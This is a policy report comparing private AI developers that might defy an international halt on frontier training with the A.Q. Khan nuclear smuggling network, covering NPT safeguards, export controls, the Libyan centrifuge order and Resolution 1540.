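# Private AI developers as holdouts, compared with the A.Q. Khan network and nuclear black markets

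## How nuclear controls work and what a private AI holdout would be

Governments use treaties, inspections and export rules to try to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small. Nine states have the bomb, and Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credit these controls with limiting it to those nine. Almost all of the rules bind governments. A company that makes vacuum pumps or machine tools has duties only where its own government has written them into national law. The Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan used the resulting gaps to build a supply network of middlemen and workshops.

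Some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would have governments agree to halt AI training above a set scale. The actors able to defy such a halt are mostly companies. Unlike Khan's middlemen, they are lawful, rich and well known. They can also open offices in other countries. A company that refused to join the agreement, or to be bound by it, would be a holdout. How much nuclear experience can teach about such a company depends on how nuclear rules apply to private firms.

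### A treaty that only states can join

The centre of the nuclear system is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has tested one since. The weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever" or help anyone else make them. The others promise not to acquire or build them, or seek help in doing so. In exchange, they keep the right to civil nuclear energy and gain a claim on other members' equipment and knowledge. All parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any party may leave on three months' notice if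 it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Only states can join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Nuclear Proliferation* (Masters, 2009), a legal study of corporations' role, gives two reasons. When diplomats drafted the treaty, only governments had the resources to design a bomb, and lawyers held that only states could make treaties or be subject to international law. Both reasons have weakened, as governments have privatised much of the nuclear industry and a would-be bomb maker can now buy most of what it needs as dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. But a corporation still exists under some country's domestic law, and governments have kept the job of regulating it for themselves.

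The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reaches companies indirectly. Each non-weapon state accepts checks on all nuclear material in peaceful use within its territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere. A private electricity company with a reactor in such a state is therefore subject to checks whether or not it agrees. The treaty's wording on exports is looser. Read literally, only the weapon states promise not to help others build a bomb. Every party must follow a narrower supply rule, which bars a state from providing nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a non-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless checks cover the material. That rule does not cover a general-purpose lathe.

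The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, rejected the idea that a state is responsible for everything its citizens and companies do. Under its commentary, which the African human-rights institute IHRDA reproduces in its case-law database, only the acts of a state's organs and of people acting under its direction, instigation or control count as the state's own. So a firm that sells centrifuge parts on its own account does not, by that sale alone, put its government in breach. But a state may be responsible if its organs should have prevented or punished a private act and failed to, according to a UN record of the Commission's debates. Controlling companies therefore mostly means getting governments to pass and enforce laws.

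### Inspectors and lists of goods

The treaty requires safeguards, which are inspections and material accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous body within the UN system, uses to check states' nuclear declarations. A state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors compare the operators' records with what they find, and they leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

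Inspectors concentrate on nuclear material because outsiders have a fair chance of noticing its production. Allison and Herzog explain that enriching uranium or extracting plutonium needs large facilities or gives off detectable emissions, while the last steps of assembling a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. However, Masters points out that the agency's ordinary mandate covers uranium, plutonium and thorium but not the components of the machines that process them. Inspectors therefore have no material to count at a workshop that only makes centrifuge parts.

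The system's other weakness came to light in 1991, when Iraq, a member of the treaty, was found to have run a large secret programme at sites it had never declared. North Korea's declarations raised similar doubts soon afterwards. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* recounts that the agency concluded safeguards had worked well on declared material but were poorly equipped to find undeclared material. Its governing board responded in May 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, an optional supplement under which a state must provide information about, and access to, every part of its fuel cycle, from mines to waste. At the end of June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, of which 144 also had an Additional Protocol. Even with an Additional Protocol, assurance comes slowly. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency had reached its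 "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, for 75 states, and was still evaluating 63 others with both agreements.

The IAEA cannot punish anyone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements to draw lessons for AI, describes how inspectors report to the agency's board, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. The Council can then order sanctions, which each member state has to apply at home. Inspectors also do not always find violations. In 2002, for example, an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme.

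Export controls legally require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, and they cover some of the equipment that safeguards miss. The main forum for agreeing on the lists is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 participating governments (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The group's own history, circulated by the IAEA as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes controls being added as gaps appeared. Seven governments first met in London in 1975, the year after India exploded a nuclear device. By 1978 the group had published guidelines with a Trigger List of specifically nuclear items, whose export triggers a demand for safeguards in the buyer's country. The group was then inactive until 1991. Iraq was found to have bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to make listed items. The group added a Dual-Use List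 in 1992 and, in 2004, a catch-all control on unlisted goods that are or may be meant for a weapons programme.

The guidelines are not binding in international law. Each government applies them through its own statutes and alone decides which licences to grant. To keep a buyer refused by one member from simply turning to another, a government that refuses a dual-use licence notifies the others, and they agree not to approve the same sale without consulting it first. This arrangement covers only members, and Masters observed in 2009 that Malaysia and Indonesia, where companies had worked for Khan's network, did not belong to the group.

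### Three assumptions

The designers of this system took three things for granted. They assumed that the dangerous actor is a state or somebody under a state's authority, that the scarce input is physical, and that the home state wants to comply. (A company's home state, here, is the one where it is incorporated and has its main staff.)

The assumption about a physical input has held up best. Fissile material remains hard to make and hide, though Allison and Herzog expect AI and 3D printing to erode that advantage.

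Trust in the home state has proved least justified. Iraq, North Korea and Iran all had safeguards agreements, and according to the European statement, the agency still could not verify Iran's highly enriched uranium in 2025. Masters distinguishes governments that are unwilling to control their companies from those that are unable to, and adds that some developing countries see export controls as a way of keeping them from technology that richer countries have. Members also disagree about how well the treaty is working. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* reported that the 2026 review conference was the third in a row to close without an agreed document. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), Arms Control Today cited diplomats who said the United States and Iran could not agree on wording about Iran.

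Nuclear controls rest on the assumption that states are the dangerous actors, and the record mostly supports it. Firms in Germany, Switzerland, Britain and elsewhere supplied weapons programmes, some knowingly and some after being misled about the buyer. But the programmes belonged to governments, and no company has built a bomb for itself. In AI, companies are the builders, and the nuclear comparison may be most useful for highlighting this difference.

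### What frontier training takes

A frontier developer is a company able to train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI, lists the technical inputs as data, algorithms and computing power, and notes that skilled people are needed to supply and combine them. Training means running an algorithm over a vast body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Training compute measures this work as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. In early 2024 the paper described large-scale training as often needing thousands of specialised chips, connected in one data centre with a large supply of electricity. Clusters have since grown a great deal, so a frontier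 developer now needs money as much as skill.

Sastry and colleagues identify chips as the one of these inputs that governments can control. Big clusters are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to deliver chips, anyone can count them, and a few firms dominate chip design, manufacturing and the lithography machines that the factories depend on. Chips resemble uranium closely enough that the paper has an appendix on the comparison.

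The resemblance ends once a model has been trained. A kilogram of enriched uranium can be in only one place, but model weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Algorithms are just as easy to copy, and better ones get more capability out of the same compute, so a fixed FLOP ceiling would permit stronger models each year unless someone kept lowering it. People also take know-how with them when they leave. Sastry and colleagues note that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from researchers who had about as much data and compute as others already had. Chips are also ambiguous evidence, because the same machines that train a new model can serve an existing one to customers. An inspector would learn much less from a hall full of them than from a cylinder of highly enriched uranium.

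Few organisations can do this work. At the end of 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are in the lead, and Chinese developers are some months behind. A halt would therefore first need the consent of the United States and China, and it would apply to far fewer firms than nuclear export controls do.

It would require more of each firm, though. A developer would have to start no training run above the agreed scale, stop any already under way, and let someone check. The checks might use measures that Sastry and colleagues describe: compulsory reports of training compute from developers and from the cloud companies that rent out chips, an international register of chips, monitoring that reveals what kind of job a cluster is running without exposing its contents, or physical limits on how many chips can work together. The paper's contributors disagree about which of these,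 if any, would be desirable. A frontier developer that obeys a halt gives up the work it was founded to do and has investors to answer to, whereas a pump maker that obeys an export ban loses one dubious customer. Masters's remark that penalties on suppliers must outweigh profit therefore applies much more strongly here.

### Four ways to hold out

If a halt on AI development relied on voluntary pledges, a developer determined to carry on could lawfully refuse to sign and would gain ground on every rival that had stopped. If governments wrote the halt into law, it would bind companies whether or not they agreed to it, as nuclear law does.

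A private AI holdout could move to another state. Masters describes how a buyer can place orders with whichever subsidiary is in the country with the most lenient law, or set up a new company there, as Khan's network did in Malaysia. For an AI company, the equivalent is a host state, meaning any state, other than its home state, where it works, rents equipment or might resettle. Staff and model weights are easy to move, but large clusters and their power supply are not, so the company would have to find chips already in the host state or get new ones past export controls.

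A private AI holdout could supply others without training anything itself. A company might obey the terms of the halt while selling chips, renting out a data centre, or passing its weights and methods to someone who does not. The nuclear parallel is closest here, since some nuclear suppliers did not know whom they were serving, and some sales, Masters notes, broke no law in force at the time. But a centrifuge supplier has to keep shipping crates, which customs officers can open, while an AI company needs to transfer its weights only once.

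An AI company could also stay where it is and hold out under the protection of its home state, if that state stays out of the agreement, joins but fails to enforce it, or withdraws. Masters shows that this is hard to punish from outside because even sanctions aimed directly at a company depend on states to apply them, and a purely domestic firm in an uncooperative country can ignore them. Few frontier developers are purely domestic, however. They buy chips from a supply chain that runs through several countries, and most want customers abroad, so other governments could withhold chips or market access.

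Moving and sheltering often go together because a company that leaves needs a new host country, but they call for different remedies. A home state can obstruct a departure by holding on to the company's people, chips or money, whereas a shelter lasts until someone persuades the government providing it to stop. This report tests the four routes against what companies and governments did in nine cases, four from nuclear and missile history and five from AI.

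## The A.Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan first bought equipment abroad for Pakistan's bomb programme, and later used the same suppliers, middlemen and shipping routes to sell to other governments. MacCalman (2016), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network*, counts middlemen and businesses in more than 20 countries and concludes that the affair confirmed a non-state actor could sell a complete nuclear weapons programme. This conclusion is a little strong, since Khan headed a state laboratory for most of those years and never finished delivering his largest order. But private firms, scattered over a dozen countries besides Pakistan, did most of the work on that order.

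### From buyer to seller

Khan came from Bhopal in India and moved to Karachi at sixteen, according to a book extract published online by Simon & Schuster. He studied metallurgy in West Germany and Belgium, earned a doctorate in 1972, and found work in the Netherlands with a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enterprise that enriches uranium for power stations. Enrichment raises the share of uranium atoms that split easily. The gas centrifuges that do this can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material.

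After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to come home and help. He left his Dutch job for good in 1976, taking stolen centrifuge designs and a list of 100 companies that supplied parts and materials (Clary 2004, *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart*). The list may have mattered more than the designs, because Pakistan had little precision industry and would have to buy nearly everything. The Dutch authorities had begun to suspect him in the autumn of 1975, but he got away. A Dutch court convicted him in 1983, but the conviction was later overturned, according to Brown Political Review's *AQ Khan's Deals for the Bomb*.

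Khan found equipment easy to buy, and later boasted that European firms "literally begged us to buy their equipment". The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not yet control dual-use goods, so its rules did not cover much of what an enrichment plant needs. Khan set up his own laboratory at Kahuta, which Pakistan's president renamed Khan Research Laboratories. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

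American intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, but in the 1980s Washington relied on Pakistan to channel aid to the Afghan fighters opposing the Soviet army. The US Congressional Research Service reports that Pakistan exploited this role to avoid nuclear sanctions and received some $600 million a year in American aid.

Clary estimates that Khan began ordering more than Pakistan needed sometime in the late 1980s. His laboratory was also switching to a newer centrifuge, which left it with old machines to dispose of. Many of his European and South African suppliers stayed with him when he turned to exporting because selling to new customers paid them much better than supplying Pakistan had, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies dossier quoted by the Independent Institute. Albright and Hinderstein (2005), in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future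 Proliferation Networks*, add that Khan was also motivated by pan-Islamic feeling and hostility to Western controls. They suspect that the technical articles he and his colleagues published in the late 1980s doubled as advertisements.

Iran became the first major customer in 1987, when it received centrifuge designs and samples. By the mid-1990s Khan relied on an agent in Dubai, Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan who ran a family computer business. Tahir had got to know Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. According to the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004), Tahir recalled shipping two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai, for which an Iranian paid about $3 million in cash, carried in two briefcases. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation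 Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) points out that Khan was in effect selling off surplus equipment. Iran said its officials met members of the network 13 times between 1994 and 1999.

Some governments Khan approached did not buy from him. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary told Iraqi intelligence that Khan would provide bomb designs, help with enrichment, and buy materials in Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai. The Iraqi weapons scientists suspected a trap and asked for a sample. They later told inspectors they never received one. Egypt and Syria reportedly turned down offers too.

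The dealings with North Korea are the least clear. In a signed statement, Khan reportedly accepted responsibility for sending the country discarded centrifuges, drawings and technical data. North Korea denied having a centrifuge programme, and Pakistan said the visits between the two countries were for cooperation on conventional weapons. Most accounts date the transfer to about 1997, based on statements by Pakistani officials.

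### The Libyan order

Libya took much longer to persuade. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008) traces the contacts to January 1984, when Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official, who judged the technology too demanding for the country. Libya bought information from the network between 1989 and 1991 but thought it had overpaid. It renewed contact in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges of the older model and parts for 200 more. Tahir described a meeting in Istanbul that year, followed by others in Casablanca and Dubai.

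In September 2000 Libya received two samples of the newer centrifuge model. It then ordered 5,000, along with all the supporting equipment, and later raised the number to 10,000. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that a plant of that size could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs a year, and that the order involved roughly a million parts. The order also included a workshop in Libya, code-named Workshop 1001, where Libyans could make spare parts and more centrifuges.

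Khan took the order and supplied the designs, while Tahir arranged the manufacturing and handled the money. Neither owned the factories, and intermediaries subcontracted the work to companies abroad. Tahir told the Malaysian police that this was a loose network with no rigid hierarchy. He was in trouble himself, so he had reason to spread the responsibility, and much of the public information about the other middlemen first came from him.

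The best-known workshop was Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), in Shah Alam, Malaysia. It belonged to Scomi, an oil-services group, and had a permanent staff of about 30. Tahir offered it an order for what he described as oil and gas parts for a customer in Dubai. SCOPE hired Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, as a full-time consultant from April 2002 on Tahir's recommendation. Tinner's father, Friedrich, had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Friedrich and a company owned by Urs's brother, Marco, procured machinery for the factory. SCOPE bought its metal from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, and the purchase did not seem unusual because the metal was not on any control list.

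SCOPE's staff noticed that Tinner took back his drawings as soon as a part was finished. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and they believed him. He also wiped the drawings from the company's computers. When he left in October 2003, he took a hard disk and his personnel file.

The Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making. Officials at the country's nuclear licensing board could not confidently identify the parts' purpose from photographs, so it is easy to believe that the factory's workers did not know it either. The finding about the managers deserves more caution because the prime minister's son controlled the company, as Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate n related supply* reported when the prime minister promised an inquiry "without fear or favour". The US State Department imposed sanctions on Scomi's chief executive in 2009 and lifted them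 in 2011.

Some of the other suppliers knew more. Tradefin Engineering, in South Africa, built the equipment that would feed uranium gas into the centrifuges and draw it out. Its owner, Johan Meyer, admitted to prosecutors that he knew the equipment was for an enrichment plant. Two Germans, Gerhard Wisser and Gotthard Lerch, were behind that part of the order. Wisser ran an engineering company in South Africa, and Lerch, who had once worked for the German vacuum-equipment maker Leybold Heraeus, provided the piping technology. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, partly from European components. Tahir named two Turkish engineers as suppliers and said that one of them had known Khan since the 1980s. He also alleged that Peter Griffin, a British businessman with interests in Dubai, had drawn up the plans for Workshop 1001 and arranged for seven or eight Libyan technicians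 to train in Spain.

Goods from these places generally went to Dubai first. Manufacturers sent them there under false end-user certificates, the documents that state who will use an export and for what. The network then repackaged the goods for Libya. SCOPE delivered four lots to a trading company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The police found no document showing that SCOPE had shipped anything to Libya.

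Estimates of what Libya paid vary. Saif al-Islam Qaddafi, the Libyan leader's son, put the country's spending on nuclear capability at $40 million, in an interview that the Libya Herald (2012) recalled. Clary cites estimates of $50 million to $100 million. SCOPE's order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or some $3.4 million at the fixed exchange rate of the time. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that its factory made 15 per cent of all the parts intended for Libya, yet the order was worth less than a tenth of even the lowest estimate of Libya's spending. Lerch charged €3.5 million for his specialist knowledge, according to The Jerusalem Post's *German guilty of aiding Libya with nukes*. The high margins seem to have been in know-how and brokerage, but the comparison is rough because parts differ so much in value.

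Parts for the newer centrifuge began to arrive in large numbers in December 2002. A year later Libya had many stationary parts but no rotating ones, so it could not assemble a complete machine from the main order. It also had most of the equipment for Workshop 1001, about two tonnes of uranium in the gaseous form that centrifuges use, and documents on building a nuclear weapon. The IAEA found that Libya could not design or make weapon components and saw no sign that it had tried.

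Albright and Hinderstein estimated in 2005 that Libya could have had the plant assembled within four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. That seems to overstate what the network could do. Tradefin had tried and failed to make the rotating part, and nobody had delivered one by the time Libya gave up its weapons program. Still, Libya had received more outside help than any inspector knew about.

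### How the order escaped notice

Libya accepted safeguards in 1980. Inspectors could check what it declared, which was essentially a Soviet-built research reactor and a small test assembly. Libya did not report the uranium gas it imported in 1985, 2000 and 2001, or tell the agency in time about its pilot centrifuge plant. It had no Additional Protocol until it agreed to apply one in December 2003.

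Smuggled parts might have gone unnoticed even with that protocol in force. States must report exports of specially designed nuclear equipment, but a smuggler describes the goods as something else, so the government has nothing to report. Albright and Hinderstein therefore wanted states to report dual-use exports to the IAEA as well, because exporters more often apply for a licence for those, even if they lie about the buyer. Knowledge is harder still to track, and Albright (2023), in *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology*, notes that the protocol's lists barely mention technical data and assistance.

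Malaysia's police argued that SCOPE had broken no rules. They were right that Malaysian law did not control such parts and that Malaysia had not signed the Additional Protocol. But they overstated their case in saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers only nuclear material, because its supply rule also covers specially designed equipment. Malaysia had not written that rule into national law, however, so SCOPE's managers in Shah Alam had no legal duty to ask what the parts were for.

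Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so its companies were poorly prepared for such a customer. Turkey and South Africa were members, which if anything helped the smugglers, because other members sent goods to firms there with hardly any check on their final use. European governments had stricter controls, which the network evaded by ordering equipment that was good enough for the job but not necessarily on a control list, and by routing it through Dubai's free zone, where officials checked little. A licensing officer saw at most one plausible order from one plausible company. Each government could have acted against the firm on its own territory if it had known there was anything to look for.

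### The seizure and Libya's confession

American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000. Albright and Hinderstein date the British and American decision to shut it down to early 2003. At about the same time, inspectors visited Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and recognised where its centrifuges came from. One inspector, Trevor Edwards, had worked at Urenco in the early 1970s, when Khan was in the Netherlands, according to the journalist Gordon Corera in the Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006). In September 2003 the IAEA's board asked all countries to help explain Iran's purchases, a request aimed mainly at Pakistan.

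The United States also had sources inside the network. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, report that the Tinner family turned on the network in 2003 and worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). According to a press account reproduced in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, the agency penetrated the SCOPE factory and used satellites to follow five containers of parts after they left Malaysia in August 2003. Swissinfo reports that Urs Tinner later said on Swiss television that he had helped bring about the seizure, on which the CIA has not commented.

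From Dubai, the network sent the containers on to Libya aboard the BBC China, a German-owned ship. American and British agencies arranged with the German and Italian authorities to divert it to Taranto, Italy, where officials searched it on 4 October 2003. The Malaysian police list 25,442 parts from the containers, packed in wooden boxes with the SCOPE logo. Interdiction worked because the smugglers had to move bulky cargo through ports and a cooperative government could reach the ship's owner.

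The same ship also carried parts from Turkey, which the searchers left on board and which went on to Libya. Tahir said he sent another Turkish consignment through Dubai two weeks later without difficulty. The Malaysian police thought this suspicious. Albright and Hinderstein attribute it to incomplete intelligence, and note that no harm followed because Libya later handed the parts over. They also suspect that early publicity about the seizure gave members of the network time to destroy evidence.

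On 19 December 2003 Libya announced it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. The United States removed the centrifuge equipment the following month. Libya's cooperation probably revealed more about the network than the seizure did, because Libya gave inspectors drawings, weapon documents and details of what it had paid. The IAEA could then compare these with shipping papers and interview some of the middlemen.

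### What became of the sellers

Pakistan's government at first resisted arresting Khan, whom most Pakistanis regarded as a national hero. US Secretary of State Colin Powell recalled calling President Pervez Musharraf in early 2004 to warn him that Washington would soon make its evidence public. Pakistan took Khan into custody on 31 January. On 4 February he appeared on television and accepted responsibility, saying his subordinates had followed his orders. Musharraf gave him a conditional pardon and kept him under house arrest. A court in Islamabad declared him a free man in 2009, and he died in 2021.

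Pakistan detained many of Khan's colleagues and prosecuted none. It released the last of them in 2006 and declared the matter closed, according to *End of AQ network* (2009). The IAEA could send Khan written questions, but Pakistan let no foreign investigator interview him. In Malaysia, the police decided to free Tahir in June 2008. An official said investigators had finished with him but the authorities would keep watching him, the Taipei Times (2008) reported.

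Germany tried Lerch twice. His first trial, in Mannheim in 2006, collapsed when the court found that the government had withheld documents. At the second, in Stuttgart, he admitted helping Libya under a deal that capped his sentence at six years. The court sentenced him to five and a half years in October 2008. According to a US diplomatic cable published by Scoop, prosecutors had struggled to get information from foreign governments, and Lerch would serve the remainder of his term on probation.

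Officials disagreed about Lerch's role. The German prosecutor said that he had helped Libya but had not belonged to Khan's network, according to DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008). BASIC's *You rang, Dr Khan?* reports that a year earlier South Africa had told the IAEA's board he was a main actor in the Libyan purchase. The judge said that Lerch knew Libya wanted nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, reported that the government had been unable to substantiate that he knowingly took part in a weapons programme. With so little foreign evidence available, a German court could establish an export offence more easily than it could determine how the whole operation worked.

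In South Africa, Wisser pleaded guilty and received an 18-year suspended sentence and three years of correctional supervision. His Swiss employee Daniel Geiges, who was seriously ill with cancer, received a 13-year suspended sentence, according to DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia*.

The Swiss case took longest. Federal prosecutors opened an investigation of the Tinner brothers in October 2004, under the law on war materiel. Swiss law forbids citizens to work for a foreign intelligence service, so the family's help to the CIA may also have been an offence. In 2007 the Swiss cabinet stopped that part of the inquiry and destroyed key evidence in the smuggling case, including designs for a nuclear warhead. The cabinet said it wanted to keep the designs from spreading. According to the Arms Control Association, a 2009 Swiss parliamentary report described American pressure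 to destroy them.

After the family confessed, prosecutors used an accelerated procedure, and in September 2012 the Federal Criminal Court reluctantly accepted a plea bargain. According to Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail*, the court sentenced Urs to 50 months and Marco to 41, which they had already served in custody, and gave Friedrich a two-year suspended sentence. Before these verdicts, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear proliferation crime no punishment* observed that nobody from the network was still in prison.

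The deterrent was therefore weak, only partly because of legal technicalities. Each country could try only its own part of a transaction that ran through several others. Prosecutors needed evidence that foreign governments sometimes did not want to share, and the Tinners had been useful to one of those governments. Most of the companies that had unknowingly worked for the network had committed no crime.

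### A private business or Pakistani policy

Khan insisted that he had acted without the knowledge of any Pakistani government. Clary, an American analyst, first called the evidence indeterminate. In his thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, Clary (2005) supported Khan's account and described him as largely a rogue actor outside state oversight.

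Part of his case concerns how Pakistan supervised its laboratories. The government had designed the programme for secrecy and results, and it gave Khan great freedom. Four agencies screened ordinary recruits, but each organisation vetted its own top officials, so Khan vouched for himself and his closest deputies. The army assigned officers near retirement to oversee security at his laboratory, and they had little reason to make trouble for a man who might give them their next job.

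Clary could also find no strategic reason for Pakistan to arm Libya, and even $100 million was a small return for the risk in a country with a defence budget of nearly $3 billion. General Aslam Beg, the army chief from 1988 to 1991, favoured an alliance with Iran, but that does not easily explain the sales to Iran, which may have begun before he took over and probably continued after he left. Pakistan already had better Chinese missiles by the time it supposedly traded centrifuges for North Korean missile technology. Clary also noted that Western governments complained about Khan without handing over usable evidence, and that they had been trying to stop Pakistan's programme all along. According to Dawn, the thesis found "no proof" that the state knew of the transfers, and cited bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland as a sign of who had profited.

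Critics of this view point to the scale and length of the trade. Khan moved equipment for well over a decade, sometimes on military cargo planes, and grew conspicuously rich. He bought a hotel in West Africa and named it after his wife. Albright and Hinderstein blame the "utter corruption and dishonesty" of successive governments, which denied everything and blocked investigations. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists discussed a report that described Khan as acting sometimes for the state and sometimes for himself, and faulted leaders who should have known what he was doing, though they may have preferred not to ask.

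A book reviewed in Open's *The Paradoxical State* argues that the Pakistani state's support for the sales depended on the customer. In the late 1980s, Beg and officers like him saw an advantage in other Muslim countries having the bomb. According to the book, the sales to Iran in the mid-1990s had no such backing, because Pakistan and Iran had fallen out over Afghanistan, but the state itself arranged a barter with North Korea. Albright and Hinderstein also think that, of the network's customers, North Korea is the one Pakistan's government most likely knew about.

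This reading fits the evidence better than a single verdict on Khan. Clary's "no proof" carries less weight because Pakistan controlled the chief witness and let no outsider question him. But his argument about motive is strong for Libya, which offered Pakistan little except money. Musharraf had removed Khan from his laboratory in March 2001, before SCOPE made its first part. By then the business could run through Dubai and the foreign workshops without Pakistan's factories. It still depended on what Khan had taken from the state: the designs, the sample machines and, according to Tahir, at least one consignment of uranium gas flown out of Pakistan.

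Every confirmed customer of the network was a state, and the network reportedly made offers to Iraq, Egypt and Syria as well. Khan's travels in Afghanistan led to suspicions that he or his associates had offered help to al-Qaeda, but Albright and Hinderstein report no confirmed sale. A plant with thousands of centrifuges needs a site, a trained staff and a government willing to hide it. That is partly why Libya could end its programme by changing its mind, even though its suppliers were still at large. A company that trains AI models for itself would have no customer government that others could persuade to give up the models.

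Exposing the network did not reverse its earlier sales. Albright and Hinderstein judge that without the network, Iran would probably not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Iran kept its machines after the exposure. Copies of the designs may also survive. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form, and investigators could not be sure they had recovered every copy.

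## Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative

Two measures against private suppliers date from the months when Khan's network collapsed. In May 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), under which governments help one another stop suspect cargo. On 28 April 2004, twelve weeks after Khan's televised confession, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws against private trade in weapons of mass destruction.

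The resolution responded to two concerns, according to *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the Stimson Center, an American research institute. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments feared that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction. They had also seen manufacturers, shippers and brokers supply more and more of what weapons-seeking states needed, and Khan's confession heightened that concern. The existing treaties left gaps because each had its own members and rules. Albright and Hinderstein similarly criticized nuclear export controls as "discriminatory and voluntary".

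### What every state must do

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* imposes three main duties on states. They must not support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use these weapons, and that also cover attempts, accomplices and finance. They must also control related materials by accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders, and regulating exports, brokering, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, along with the financing and transport that support the trade.

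Several of these controls would have touched the Libyan order, since Tahir was a broker, Dubai a trans-shipment point and SCOPE an exporter.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which concerns threats to international peace. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. What the Council "decides" under Chapter VII binds every UN member, including those that had no vote. A state therefore cannot opt out of Resolution 1540, though it can stay out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or leave it. The wording is weaker on cooperation against trafficking, which the Council only "calls upon" states to undertake.

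In *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)*, a commentary for APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, the Japanese international lawyer Masahiko Asada writes that the resolution binds every state, unlike the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, and covers transit and finance, which the older controls had neglected. But the Council set no deadline, so technically no state is ever in breach for not having finished implementing it. The Council also asked for "appropriate effective" controls without explaining what those were, and Asada notes that many developing countries would not know what laws to write.

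The Council also supplied no list of goods. It defined the materials to control as those covered by relevant treaties and arrangements or included on national control lists. Asada points out that the countries that most need a list are those that have no national list and are outside the arrangements. He suggests that the Council make binding the lists it has already reproduced for its sanctions on North Korea. Even those would have missed some of Khan's trade. Finished centrifuge parts are on the suppliers' lists, but the metal that SCOPE bought to make them was not.

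### The committee and its figures

The Council set up the 1540 Committee, made up of all its members, to follow up the resolution, at first for two years. It has renewed the mandate several times, and the current one runs until the end of November 2032. A group of experts does much of the work. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council, only six of the nine expert posts were filled in March 2026. The committee also had no chair, because Council members were still negotiating who would lead which committee. The committee must finish a full review of how states are carrying out the resolution by December 2027.

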